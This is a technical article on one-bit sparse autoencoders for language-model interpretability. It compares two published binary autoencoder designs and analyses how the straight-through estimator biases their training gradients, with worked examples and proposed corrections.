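# One-bit sparse autoencoders and the straight-through estimator: effects on reconstruction, feature independence and interpretability

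## What a one-bit sparse autoencoder is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a language model. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few active features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that a person can work out what each feature stands for. In an ordinary SAE, each active feature has a strength, a positive number that sets how much of the feature goes into the sum. In a one-bit SAE, each feature is either on or off, and the network has to rebuild the state using only which features are on.

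Two groups have published designs of this kind, in papers that first appeared in September 2025. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, built a top-k binary coder by taking a standard autoencoder that keeps the k strongest features for each token and setting all of those features to 1. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, built an entropy-trained binary autoencoder, which applies a step function to every feature and relies on penalties during training to keep most features off. Both papers shorten the name of their model to "BAE", but the networks differ in how many features may be on, in what the training penalises and often in what the network predicts. Quirke and colleagues advise against binary coders for most purposes, while Cho and colleagues report that their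 model produced more interpretable features than any other method they compared.

### Activation vectors and polysemantic neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. This list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 2,048 in Llama 3.2-1B, one of the models that Cho and colleagues studied. Later layers get all their information about a token from vectors like these, so the vectors are a natural place to look for what the model represents.

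Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails, because most neurons in language models (units of a layer that each output one number) appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

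*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) works from two hypotheses that would explain the pattern. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, not necessarily one aligned with a single neuron. The superposition hypothesis adds that the model uses more such directions than the space has dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. Each neuron then picks up a little of many unrelated directions, which makes it appear polysemantic.

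### Rebuilding the vector from features

If the hypotheses hold, the task is to find the directions and to find out which few of them are present at a given token. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $d$. The encoder computes one number per feature, the pre-activation:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

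An activation function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activations into the code $f = \sigma(\pi(x))$, in which most entries are zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is feature $i$'s direction and $f_i$ is its strength. Training adjusts all the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two equations, so the basic setup has not changed for years. Much of the work has gone into $\sigma$ and ways to keep the code sparse.

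Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the simplest choice, the ReLU, on a language model with a single layer. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of that work, gives the scale: a layer of 512 neurons became more than 4,000 features. The ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Nothing in this function limits how many features are active, so the training loss has to. Templeton and colleagues, who scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, minimised

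$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

averaged over the training data. The second term, an L1 penalty, charges for the total strength in the code. The factor $\|d_i\|_2$ closes a loophole: without it, training could halve every strength, double the length of every decoder direction, and lower the penalty with no change in the output. Strength and decoder length are interchangeable in a sparse autoencoder, and this matters a good deal once the strength is gone. With the penalty in place, the largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

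The L1 penalty has a side effect. It pulls every strength towards zero, including the strengths of features that ought to be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by removing the penalty and fixing the number of active features directly:

$$f = \text{TopK}(\pi(x))$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is essentially just the reconstruction error.

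Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, put a separate threshold $\theta_i > 0$ on each feature:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

where $H$ is the step function, 1 above zero and 0 below. They motivate it with a feature whose pre-activation is high when the concept is present, and low but sometimes still positive when the concept is absent. A ReLU lets those small positive values through as false alarms. Lowering the encoder's bias would silence them, but it would also subtract the same amount from every genuine strength. The threshold removes the false alarms and leaves the large values untouched, so the question of whether a feature is active comes apart from the question of how strongly.

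A transcoder has the same parts and another target. It takes the input of a component of the language model, usually a feedforward block (MLP), and learns to predict that component's output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from input to output and called the result a skip-transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

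In one test of interpretability, a second language model judges whether highlighted tokens fit a feature's explanation. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, skip-transcoder features scored 86.4% on this test and sparse autoencoder features scored 74.6%, both with 32 active features. When Paulo and colleagues spliced each network into the model, the skip-transcoder raised prediction loss by 0.73% and the sparse autoencoder by 1.10%. Quirke and colleagues therefore ran most of their experiments on skip-transcoders, whereas Cho and colleagues reconstructed the activation vectors. Both kinds of network count as continuous coders if their active features have real-valued strengths.

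Two failures recur in all of them. The first is dead features, which never or almost never become active and so waste space in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed off over ten million tokens, and found about 2% dead in a dictionary of 1 million features, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They cut the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that brings dead features back into use.

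A dense feature has the opposite problem. It is active on so many tokens that it is hard to say what they have in common. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count a feature as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features, fewer than 0.06%, or fewer than 80, were dense, and these tended to be less interpretable than the rest. There are few of them, but each takes part in far more reconstructions than a feature that is active on one token in 100,000.

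### Why drop the strength

Quirke and colleagues started from the observation that many features make sense only when they activate strongly. In one example, they took a feature from a continuous skip-transcoder trained on the language model SmolLM2-135M and sorted its activations by strength into ten equal groups, or deciles. In the top seven deciles, the feature fires inside docstrings, the explanatory text at the head of a Python function, where it can fire on several kinds of token. In the bottom three, it fires in a wider range of contexts unrelated to code. A language model asked to explain the feature from examples gave a loose description of special characters and symbols that mark comments, code blocks, parameters and mathematical operations. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would call this a docstring feature, but that label would be wrong for roughly three in ten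 activations.

One feature is weak evidence about the rest, but other results support the same conclusion. Paulo and colleagues tested explanations on examples at different activation strengths and found that accuracy falls as activations weaken, faster for sparse autoencoders than for transcoders. Gao and colleagues attribute part of top-k's success to its clamping small activations to zero. When they fitted simple token patterns to features in GPT-2 small, recall was more than 1.5 times as high under top-k as under ReLU, at a similar number of active features, and precision was only slightly worse. Removing weak activations seems to help, at least to the extent that top-k removes them.

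Another worry is that a feature's exact strength might carry information that its label misses. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) gives an example in which a later part of the network takes the strength $x$ of one feature and computes $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$. The largest of the three is $x$ when the strength is below 1, $2x - 1$ when it is between 1 and 2, and $5x - 7$ when it is above 2. A single direction can thus carry three separate signals, and a label such as "docstring" would cover at most one of them. The paper also cites earlier work on the possibility that networks "smuggle" information through low activations that nobody inspects. A feature that can only be 0 or 1 cannot carry extra information in its strength.

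A feature's strength is also hard to interpret. A value of 0.52 could mean that the concept is faintly present in the text, or that the model is only moderately confident that it is present. For this reason, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoder features to test hypotheses about collections of text, by default discards the strengths and records only whether each feature is present. It uses ordinary sparse autoencoders and rounds the strengths after training, so the features themselves don't change.

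However, some properties, such as sentiment and colour, come in degrees, which a single on/off feature cannot express. Tamkin and colleagues share this concern, but argue that a network with on/off features can still express degrees by switching on several features at once or by using a separate feature for each level. Quirke and colleagues suggest that a future coder might mix binary and continuous features.

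A less obvious problem is that setting the strengths to 1 keeps the docstring feature's weak activations and makes one from the bottom decile count as much as one from the top. This can help only if training changes which tokens the feature fires on. There is reason to expect this, because a weak, doubtful activation now adds the feature's full vector to the output and increases reconstruction error more when it is wrong. But the definition of the coder does not guarantee it.

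Cho and colleagues adopted on/off features for a different reason. They wanted to reduce dense and dead features, which they attribute to enforcing sparsity on one token at a time without considering how often a feature fires across many tokens. They therefore wanted a loss that penalises the entropy of the features over a whole batch. Computing entropy for long vectors of real numbers takes an enormous amount of computation, but estimating it for bits takes little, so they rounded the code to bits.

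### The two one-bit designs

The top-k binary coder adds one operation to a top-k autoencoder:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Binarise replaces every positive entry with 1 and every other entry with 0, so at most $k$ features can be on. Gao and colleagues note that the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of $k$, so in practice exactly $k$ features are nearly always on. Quirke and colleagues used values of $k$ from 16 to 128.

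The entropy-trained binary autoencoder has no top-k step. Cho and colleagues write the activation vector as a row, so the matrices stand on the right:

$$\hat{x} = \Gamma(x\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} + b, \qquad \Gamma(z)_i = \begin{cases} 1 & z_i \geq 0 \\ 0 & z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The dictionary has four times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, or 8,192 for Llama 3.2-1B. No parameter $k$ fixes how many features are active for each token, so the count can range from a few to thousands. Only the training losses, which penalise the entropy and covariance of the bits over a minibatch, push the count down. A step function has no usable gradient, so both designs need a substitute for training.

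For example, a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of eight features might encode a two-number activation vector as the pre-activations 2.6, 0.3, −0.4, 1.1, −1.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.9. Each activation function turns these into a different code.

| Activation function | Code | Features on |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.6, 0.3, 0, 1.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2.6, 0, 0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
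| Top-k, k = 3 | 2.6, 0.3, 0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Top-k binary coder, k = 3 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Entropy-trained binary autoencoder | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4 |

Both binary codes give feature 2 (pre-activation 0.3) the same value as feature 1 (2.6). The step at zero also turns on feature 6 (0.1), which top-k leaves off.

Now the decoder. Let features 1, 2 and 4 have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, and ignore the bias. The continuous top-k code gives

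$$2.6\,(1, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 1) + 1.1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.26,\ 1.18)$$

while the binary code with the same decoder gives (1.6, 1.8), which is too short and points the wrong way. To repair this the decoder vectors have to take over the missing scale. If they become (2.6, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0.66, 0.88), the binary coder also outputs (3.26, 1.18).

That works only for this token. Suppose that on another token the pre-activation of feature 1 is 1.3 and the others are unchanged. The continuous output moves to (1.96, 1.18), but the binary code does not change, so the binary output stays at (3.26, 1.18). If the two tokens are equally common, the best single length for the first decoder vector is the average, 1.95, which leaves an error of 0.65 on each token. The decoder can store a typical strength for each feature, but not the variation around it. Recovering that variation takes more features, such as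 one that adds 1.3 whenever the concept is present and another that adds a further 1.3 when the concept is strong. In a top-k binary coder, the extra feature uses up one of the $k$ places.

Quirke and colleagues describe decoder vectors of length one as standard for sparse autoencoders, and drop the constraint for transcoders. In a binary autoencoder that kept it, every active feature would add a vector of the same length. The constraint is therefore much more restrictive here than in a continuous coder, where activation strengths can vary those lengths. Any measurement that depends on the length of decoder vectors will also differ between binary and continuous coders for reasons of scale alone.

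The equation published by Cho and colleagues has an output bias $b$ but no bias inside the step function. Doubling the activation vector therefore doubles every pre-activation without changing its sign, so their encoder gives a vector and its double the same code. Cho and colleagues suggest that binary features can distinguish things that share a direction but differ in distance. Their encoder can do this only where another part of the activation vector, such as a component common to all tokens, acts as a threshold. The top-k binary coder has an encoder bias, so the vector's length can affect which features are on.

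A skip-transcoder keeps its linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ when the code becomes binary. Each feature is then either on or off, but the output also depends on this real-valued term, which carries whatever graded information a linear map can transmit directly from the input.

Each paper also describes a variant. Quirke and colleagues replaced top-k with GroupMax, which divides the features into $k$ equal groups and keeps the largest in each. With two groups of four in the example above, features 1 and 6 would be on. Feature 4 would be off, even though its pre-activation is much higher than feature 6's, because it shares a group with feature 1. Cho and colleagues tried more-bit decoding, which reads each run of $C$ bits as a binary number, divides it by $2^C - 1$ and passes the result to the decoder. With two bits per feature, the possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This restores a coarse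 measure of the feature's strength, and the entropy penalty still applies to the bits.

### Methods that are easy to confuse with it

JumpReLU causes the most confusion, partly because Rajamanoharan and colleagues also train it with a substitute gradient for a step function. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits JumpReLU with "near-binary on-off feature behavior", but this is true only of the gate. The function multiplies the step by the pre-activation, so an active feature can have any strength above its threshold, as the 2.6 and 1.1 in the table show. JumpReLU removes the weakest activations, which is part of what Quirke and colleagues wanted, but it keeps any information that a network might encode in the exact value of a strong activation.

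The codebook features of Tamkin and colleagues are closer to a one-bit sparse autoencoder. Their method compares an activation vector with every vector in a learned codebook by cosine similarity, picks the $k$ most similar, and replaces the activation with their unweighted sum. Each chosen vector is added at a fixed size, so each entry in the code is either on or off. The method uses the same vectors to match the activation and to rebuild it, whereas a sparse autoencoder has a separate encoder and decoder.

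The larger difference is that Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself with codebooks inside it. On an artificial task with 100 hidden states, where each feedforward layer had only 128 neurons, codes picked out individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best matching neurons. In a language model with 410 million parameters, codebooks on the attention heads with $k = 8$ lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%. Both results come from networks that had adapted to the codebooks, so an interpretation describes the new model rather than the original. When they kept the language model fixed in preliminary experiments and trained the codebooks on reconstruction alone, performance was significantly worse. A one-bit sparse autoencoder normally works under this harder condition, with the language model fixed.

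Rounding can also come after training. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send activation vectors over a channel, and ask how many bits the message needs. For $L_0$ active features out of $D$, with $B$ bits for each strength, they give the upper bound

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

If each active feature's strength is stored in 7 bits (an 8-bit number with the sign fixed as positive), an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 uses 1,405 bits per token. About 950 of those bits identify the active features, and the other 455 record their strengths. A one-bit code drops the strengths, which are roughly a third of the bits, but this count does not show how much the reconstruction depends on them.

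In a separate experiment on images of handwritten digits, about 5 bits per active feature were enough to keep the reconstruction error almost unchanged. This doesn't show that those bits can be removed entirely, and the features in that work had formed with their strengths available. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested that later work might add the entropy to the training loss and use a substitute gradient, which is close to what Cho and colleagues later did. Quirke and colleagues mention another case of rounding after training, a text classifier by Gallifant and colleagues that sums the strongest feature activations over all tokens, then converts each total to 0 or 1 with a fixed threshold.

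Vector quantisation also produces a discrete code, but a codebook can distinguish far fewer cases than the same number of on/off features. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) assign each token's hidden state to the nearest vector in a codebook and treat all tokens with the same assignment as examples of one concept. A codebook with eight entries can therefore distinguish eight cases. Eight on/off features allow 56 combinations if exactly three are on, and 256 if any number can be on, though a real encoder will reach only some of them. A sparse code can also use separate features to represent that a token is French, part of a question and about money, whereas a quantiser needs a separate entry for that combination.

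"One-bit" here describes only the code. In both one-bit autoencoders, the encoder and decoder weights remain real numbers, and the language model under study keeps its own precision. Low-precision training, by contrast, stores the weights or activations of a whole network in a few bits, usually to save memory and computing time. Cho and colleagues did take their rounding step, and the idea of estimating a gradient for it, from earlier research on binary neural networks, where the same training problem arises.

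## The gradient through a step function

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each weight, backpropagation computes how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and the optimiser then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation uses the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of all the operations between the weight and the loss, so the product is zero if any one of them is zero.

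In a one-bit autoencoder, the step function supplies that zero. Let $z$ be a feature's pre-activation, $b = H(z)$ its bit and $w$ its encoder weights, so that $z$ is $w \cdot x$ plus any bias. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\; H'(z)\; x$$

The step is flat on both sides of zero, so $H'(z) = 0$ everywhere except at zero, where the derivative does not exist. If $z$ moves from 0.30 to 0.31, the bit stays at 1 and the loss does not change. The encoder therefore gets no gradient from any token and keeps its starting weights. The decoder can still learn, but only to reconstruct the input from the bits an untrained encoder produces.

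### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator (STE) leaves the forward pass alone, so the network still computes hard zeros and ones. In the backward pass, a chosen function $s(z)$ takes the place of $H'(z)$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\; s(z)\; x$$

The simplest choice is $s(z) = 1$, which treats the step as the identity function. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) calls the result a coarse gradient and notes that it is generally not the gradient of any function. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss if its steps are small enough, but with a coarse gradient this is not guaranteed without a separate proof.

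Yin and colleagues trace the idea to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's single-layer classifier of the 1950s, whose learning rule passes the error back unchanged through a hard threshold. Geoffrey Hinton described a version for deeper networks in a 2012 lecture. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) then named the method and compared it with alternatives.

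They studied units that switch on at random, with probability $S(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, the sigmoid of the unit's input $a$. Any single outcome is still 0 or 1, but the average loss over many outcomes changes smoothly with $a$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial a} = S(a)\,\big(1 - S(a)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(1) - L(0)\big]$$

The sigmoid factor is the rate at which the probability that the bit is on rises with $a$. The bracket is how much the bit changes the loss. Computing the bracket exactly requires running the rest of the network with each bit flipped in turn, which is far too slow for thousands of bits. The estimator replaces the bracket with $\partial L / \partial b$, because backpropagation computes that slope for all bits at once. Keeping the sigmoid factor gives the sigmoid-derivative version of the estimator, and dropping it gives the identity version.

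Bengio and colleagues called the identity version "clearly a biased estimator", meaning that its average differs from the true gradient. They added that it has the right sign when there is only one layer of such units. In their experiment, one network received images of handwritten digits and used 2,000 binary gates, each on about 10% of the time, to switch parts of a second network on or off. The straight-through estimator reached a test error of 1.39%. An unbiased estimator, which needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates, reached 1.89%, and the best network without noise or hard gates reached 1.60%. They got better results without the sigmoid factor.

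*MuProp* (2015) introduced an unbiased estimator that significantly outperformed the straight-through estimator on certain tasks. Choosing between the two involves a tradeoff between bias and variance. An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but a single sample may be so noisy that training becomes very slow.

The name can refer to either version. Bengio and colleagues credited the identity version to Hinton. Yin and colleagues did too, and credited the sigmoid version to Bengio's group. Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, went back to Hinton's lecture and found the attribution reversed. Hinton had proposed picking the bit at random in the forward pass and acting in the backward pass as if the network had transmitted the probability, which is the sigmoid version. *A Principled Bayesian Framework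 for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) also criticizes the use of the term for both versions.

### The sigmoid in the two one-bit designs

Both one-bit papers chose the sigmoid, although the identity had done better for Bengio's group. Cho and colleagues define the substitute derivative as

$$s(z) = S(z)\,\big(1 - S(z)\big)$$

This is 0.25 at a pre-activation of 0 and about 0.007 at 5 or −5. For the same slope $\partial L/\partial b$, a bit that far from the threshold therefore gets less than 3% of the gradient of a bit at the threshold. They cite earlier work on binary networks by Hubara and colleagues, which used another substitute, equal to 1 for inputs between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere.

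Quirke and colleagues also use a sigmoid, and report that a temperature of 2 made training more stable. They do not give a formula. By the usual convention, a temperature $T$ divides the pre-activation:

$$s_T(z) = \frac{1}{T}\; S(z/T)\,\big(1 - S(z/T)\big)$$

| Pre-activation | Identity | Sigmoid, no temperature | Sigmoid, divided by 2 | Sigmoid, multiplied by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
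| 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0066 | 0.035 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0033 | almost 0 |

Dividing the pre-activation by a temperature of 2 halves the gradient at the threshold and makes it five times as large at 5. The curve becomes twice as wide, but the area under it stays at 1. Multiplying by the temperature would instead make the curve taller and narrower. An implementation could also divide but leave out the factor $1/T$, which would keep the gradient at 0.25 at zero and make it 0.07 at 5. Division makes stability easier to explain, because the gradient changes less abruptly as the pre-activation moves, but the paper does not settle whether the temperature divides or multiplies.

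The numbers in the table also depend on the scale of the pre-activations, which doesn't affect the forward pass. Doubling all the encoder weights in the entropy-trained binary autoencoder flips no bits, but it moves a pre-activation from 2.5 to 5 and cuts the substitute derivative from 0.07 to 0.007. Adding the same positive amount to every pre-activation in the top-k binary coder leaves the same $k$ features on but shrinks the gradient of each. Shekhovtsov and Yanush describe a general defect of hand-picked substitutes, which is that two networks that make identical predictions can get different gradients. They think this partly explains why researchers have tried so many substitutes and have had to tune their scale.

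### The error for a single bit

Neither one-bit paper calculates how accurate its substitute gradient is. The short derivation below does this for squared error, starting from the definitions.

Take one feature with decoder vector $d$. Let $r$ be the residual, which is the target minus the output bias and the contributions of all other features (and minus the linear path, in a skip-transcoder). The squared loss is $L(b) = |r - b\,d|^2$, so switching the bit on changes the loss by

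$$L(1) - L(0) = -2\,d \cdot r + |d|^2$$

The feature should be on when this is negative, that is, when $d \cdot r$ is greater than half of $|d|^2$. The estimator uses the slope of the loss instead:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -2\,d \cdot r + 2b\,|d|^2 = \begin{cases} -2\,d \cdot r & \text{if the bit is off} \\ -2\,d \cdot r + 2\,|d|^2 & \text{if the bit is on} \end{cases}$$

The correct training signal is the loss at $b = 1$ minus the loss at $b = 0$, but the straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss at the bit's current value. Because the loss is a parabola in $b$, this slope is too low by $|d|^2$ when the bit is off and too high by $|d|^2$ when it is on.

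A negative slope makes gradient descent raise the pre-activation, and a positive slope makes it lower the pre-activation. If $d \cdot r$ lies between 0 and $|d|^2$, the slope is negative when the bit is off and positive when it is on. The estimator then pushes the bit to flip from whichever state it is in. With $|d|^2 = 4$:

| $d \cdot r$ | True change from switching on | Estimator, bit off | Estimator, bit on |
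|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | +6 |
| 3 | −2 | −6 | +2 |
| 4 | −4 | −8 | 0 |

When $d \cdot r = 1$, the feature should be off. The estimator pushes it off if it is on, though three times as hard as it should, but pushes it on if it is already off. When $d \cdot r = 3$, the feature should be on, and the estimator pushes it the wrong way only if it is already on. In both cases, the estimator pushes a bit that is in the right state towards the wrong one. If the residual stays the same, the pre-activation moves towards zero, crosses it, and then moves back.

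The factor $s(z)$ is always positive, so it changes the size of these pushes but not their direction. Cho and colleagues use the length of the error as their reconstruction loss, rather than its square, which also rescales the slope without changing its sign. The range from 0 to $|d|^2$ is therefore the same for both designs. The first two rows of the table contradict the claim of Bengio and colleagues that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer, since each design has only one layer of bits.

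Active tokens commonly fall in this range. The decoder gets true gradients, and for a given set of tokens on which the feature is on, the $d$ that minimizes squared error is the average of $r$ over those tokens. With that $d$, the average of $d \cdot r$ over them is $|d|^2$, so the typical active token is at the upper edge of the range, as in the last row. Switching the feature off there would raise the squared error by 4, but the estimator gives a slope of zero. On active tokens where $d \cdot r$ is below $|d|^2$, the estimator lowers the pre-activation, even though the feature still reduces the error on many of them.

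The way the slope is calculated explains the last row. The slope is the gradient that a continuous coder would compute for a feature with a strength of 1. It measures whether a strength of 1.01 would be better than 1, and on average it would not be when the decoder vector is well fitted. But a one-bit coder can only set the strength to 1 or 0.

Shekhovtsov and Yanush give a way to remove the error. They prove that, for bits sampled at random, the sigmoid version (or its equivalent for another noise distribution) is unbiased whenever the loss is multilinear, meaning linear in each bit if the others stay fixed. Squared error contains $b^2$ and so fails the test. But 0 and 1 are their own squares, so $b$ can stand in for $b^2$ without changing the loss of any actual code. They work with bits of −1 and 1. For bits of 0 and 1, the corrected loss is

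$$\tilde{L} = L + \sum_i b_i\,(1 - b_i)\,|d_i|^2$$

The added term is always zero, and so is its gradient with respect to the decoder. Its slope in $b_i$ is $+|d_i|^2$ when the bit is off and $-|d_i|^2$ when it is on, which is exactly the amount missing from the estimator's gradient. With the correction, the slope in either state is $-2\,d \cdot r + |d|^2$. Neither of the two one-bit papers includes such a term in its published loss. This correction would suit the squared error that Quirke and colleagues minimise, but the unsquared length in the other design would need a different one.

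Correcting each bit separately does not solve the problem of several bits flipping together. Suppose two features that are off have the same decoder vector, with $|d|^2 = 4$ and $d \cdot r = 4$. Switching on either one alone lowers the squared error by 4, but switching on both leaves it unchanged, because the output then overshoots the target by as much as it fell short before. A continuous coder can raise both strengths gradually and stop when their sum is right, but two bits that cross the threshold in the same training step overshoot.

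The gradient of Cho and colleagues' entropy penalty also reaches the encoder through the estimator, but with much less error. The penalty depends on the fraction of inputs in a minibatch of 512 that activate a feature. Flipping one bit changes this fraction by 1/512, and the penalty is nearly linear over a change that small, except for features that are almost never on in the batch. The estimator's gradients are therefore more accurate for the entropy penalty, which encourages sparsity, than for the reconstruction loss.

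### What a narrow window does

For squared error, the average of the two slopes is exactly right. In the table, −2 and +6 average to +2, and −6 and +2 average to −2. If a feature's gradient came equally from tokens where it is barely on and tokens where it is barely off, the errors would cancel without any correction to the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this cancellation to train the thresholds of JumpReLU autoencoders.

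Their loss is the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature. A threshold $\theta_i$ appears in it only inside step functions, so on any one token a small change in the threshold almost never has an effect. Over a large set of tokens it does. Raising the threshold slightly switches the feature off on the few tokens whose pre-activations lie just above it. Each of them saves the penalty $\lambda$ and changes the reconstruction error by some amount, and the number of such tokens depends on how densely the pre-activations lie around the threshold. The expected loss therefore has a derivative:

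$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; \pi_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the feature's pre-activations at the threshold, and the inner average is over tokens whose pre-activations lie exactly there. No finite batch contains such tokens, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use tokens near the threshold. Their substitute derivative for the step is $-1/\varepsilon$ if the pre-activation falls within a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold, and zero otherwise. For the JumpReLU, they multiply this by $\theta_i$, the height of the jump. They prove that the average gradient over a batch is then a kernel density estimate of the true derivative. This standard method estimates how densely data lie around a point by counting the data in a small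 window and dividing by the window's width.

Widening the window makes the gradient estimate less noisy because it includes more tokens, but also more biased because some of those tokens carry little information about the threshold. A width of 0.001 worked well across models and layers on activation vectors first scaled to a standard size.

The cancellation appears in their proof as a factor of one half. They define the step to be ½ at zero, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in the exact derivative includes half of feature $i$'s contribution, $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i d_i$. In a real batch, each token's reconstruction includes the full contribution if the token is just above the threshold and none of it if the token is just below. A narrow symmetric window contains nearly equal numbers of both, so the average contribution is about half.

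The same argument carries over to a one-bit feature, again as a calculation that neither one-bit paper makes. If the encoder bias rises slightly, the bit switches on for tokens just below zero, and the expected loss changes at the rate

$$p(0)\;\mathbb{E}\big[-2\,d \cdot r + |d|^2 \;\big|\; z = 0\,\big]$$

If $s(z)$ is replaced with a window of width $\varepsilon$ around zero, tokens in the upper half of the window contribute $-2\,d \cdot r + 2|d|^2$ and tokens in the lower half contribute $-2\,d \cdot r$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the split of tokens between the two halves approaches equality, provided that the density has no jump at zero, and the estimate approaches the true derivative. The same holds for the encoder weights, with each token's contribution multiplied by its activation vector $x$.

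The sigmoid derivative is also a window, but a wide one. It falls to half its height at a pre-activation of about 1.8 on either side of zero, or 3.5 if pre-activations are divided by a temperature of 2. For a sparse feature, most tokens in such a window are ones where the feature is off. Suppose, for illustration, that a feature's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and are positive on 1% of tokens. The sigmoid derivative without temperature then places about 97.5% of its weight on tokens where the feature is off. The errors from tokens where it is on cancel little of the error from these, so the estimator understates the cost of switching the feature on by about 95% of $|d|^2$. With a window of width 0.1, 53% of the weight would fall on tokens where the feature is off and 47% on tokens where it is on.

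A one-bit coder cannot simply adopt the narrow window, though, because the estimator is its encoder's only source of gradient. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the estimator trains only the thresholds. The encoder weights get ordinary gradients through the strengths of the active features, so every token that activates a feature helps train its direction. In a one-bit coder with a window of 0.001, a feature's encoder weights would get a gradient only from the few tokens whose pre-activations fall almost exactly on the boundary. If there were no such tokens, those weights would get no gradient at all.

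### After top-k, only one side remains

The entropy-trained binary autoencoder applies its step to every pre-activation, so both on and off features get gradients, and their errors can at least partly cancel. In the top-k binary coder, the backward pass through top-k sends gradients only to the $k$ selected features, so nearly every feature that gets a gradient is on. Its slope is $-2\,d \cdot r + 2|d|^2$, which is too high by $|d|^2$. Off features do not offset this error, and narrowing the window does not help.

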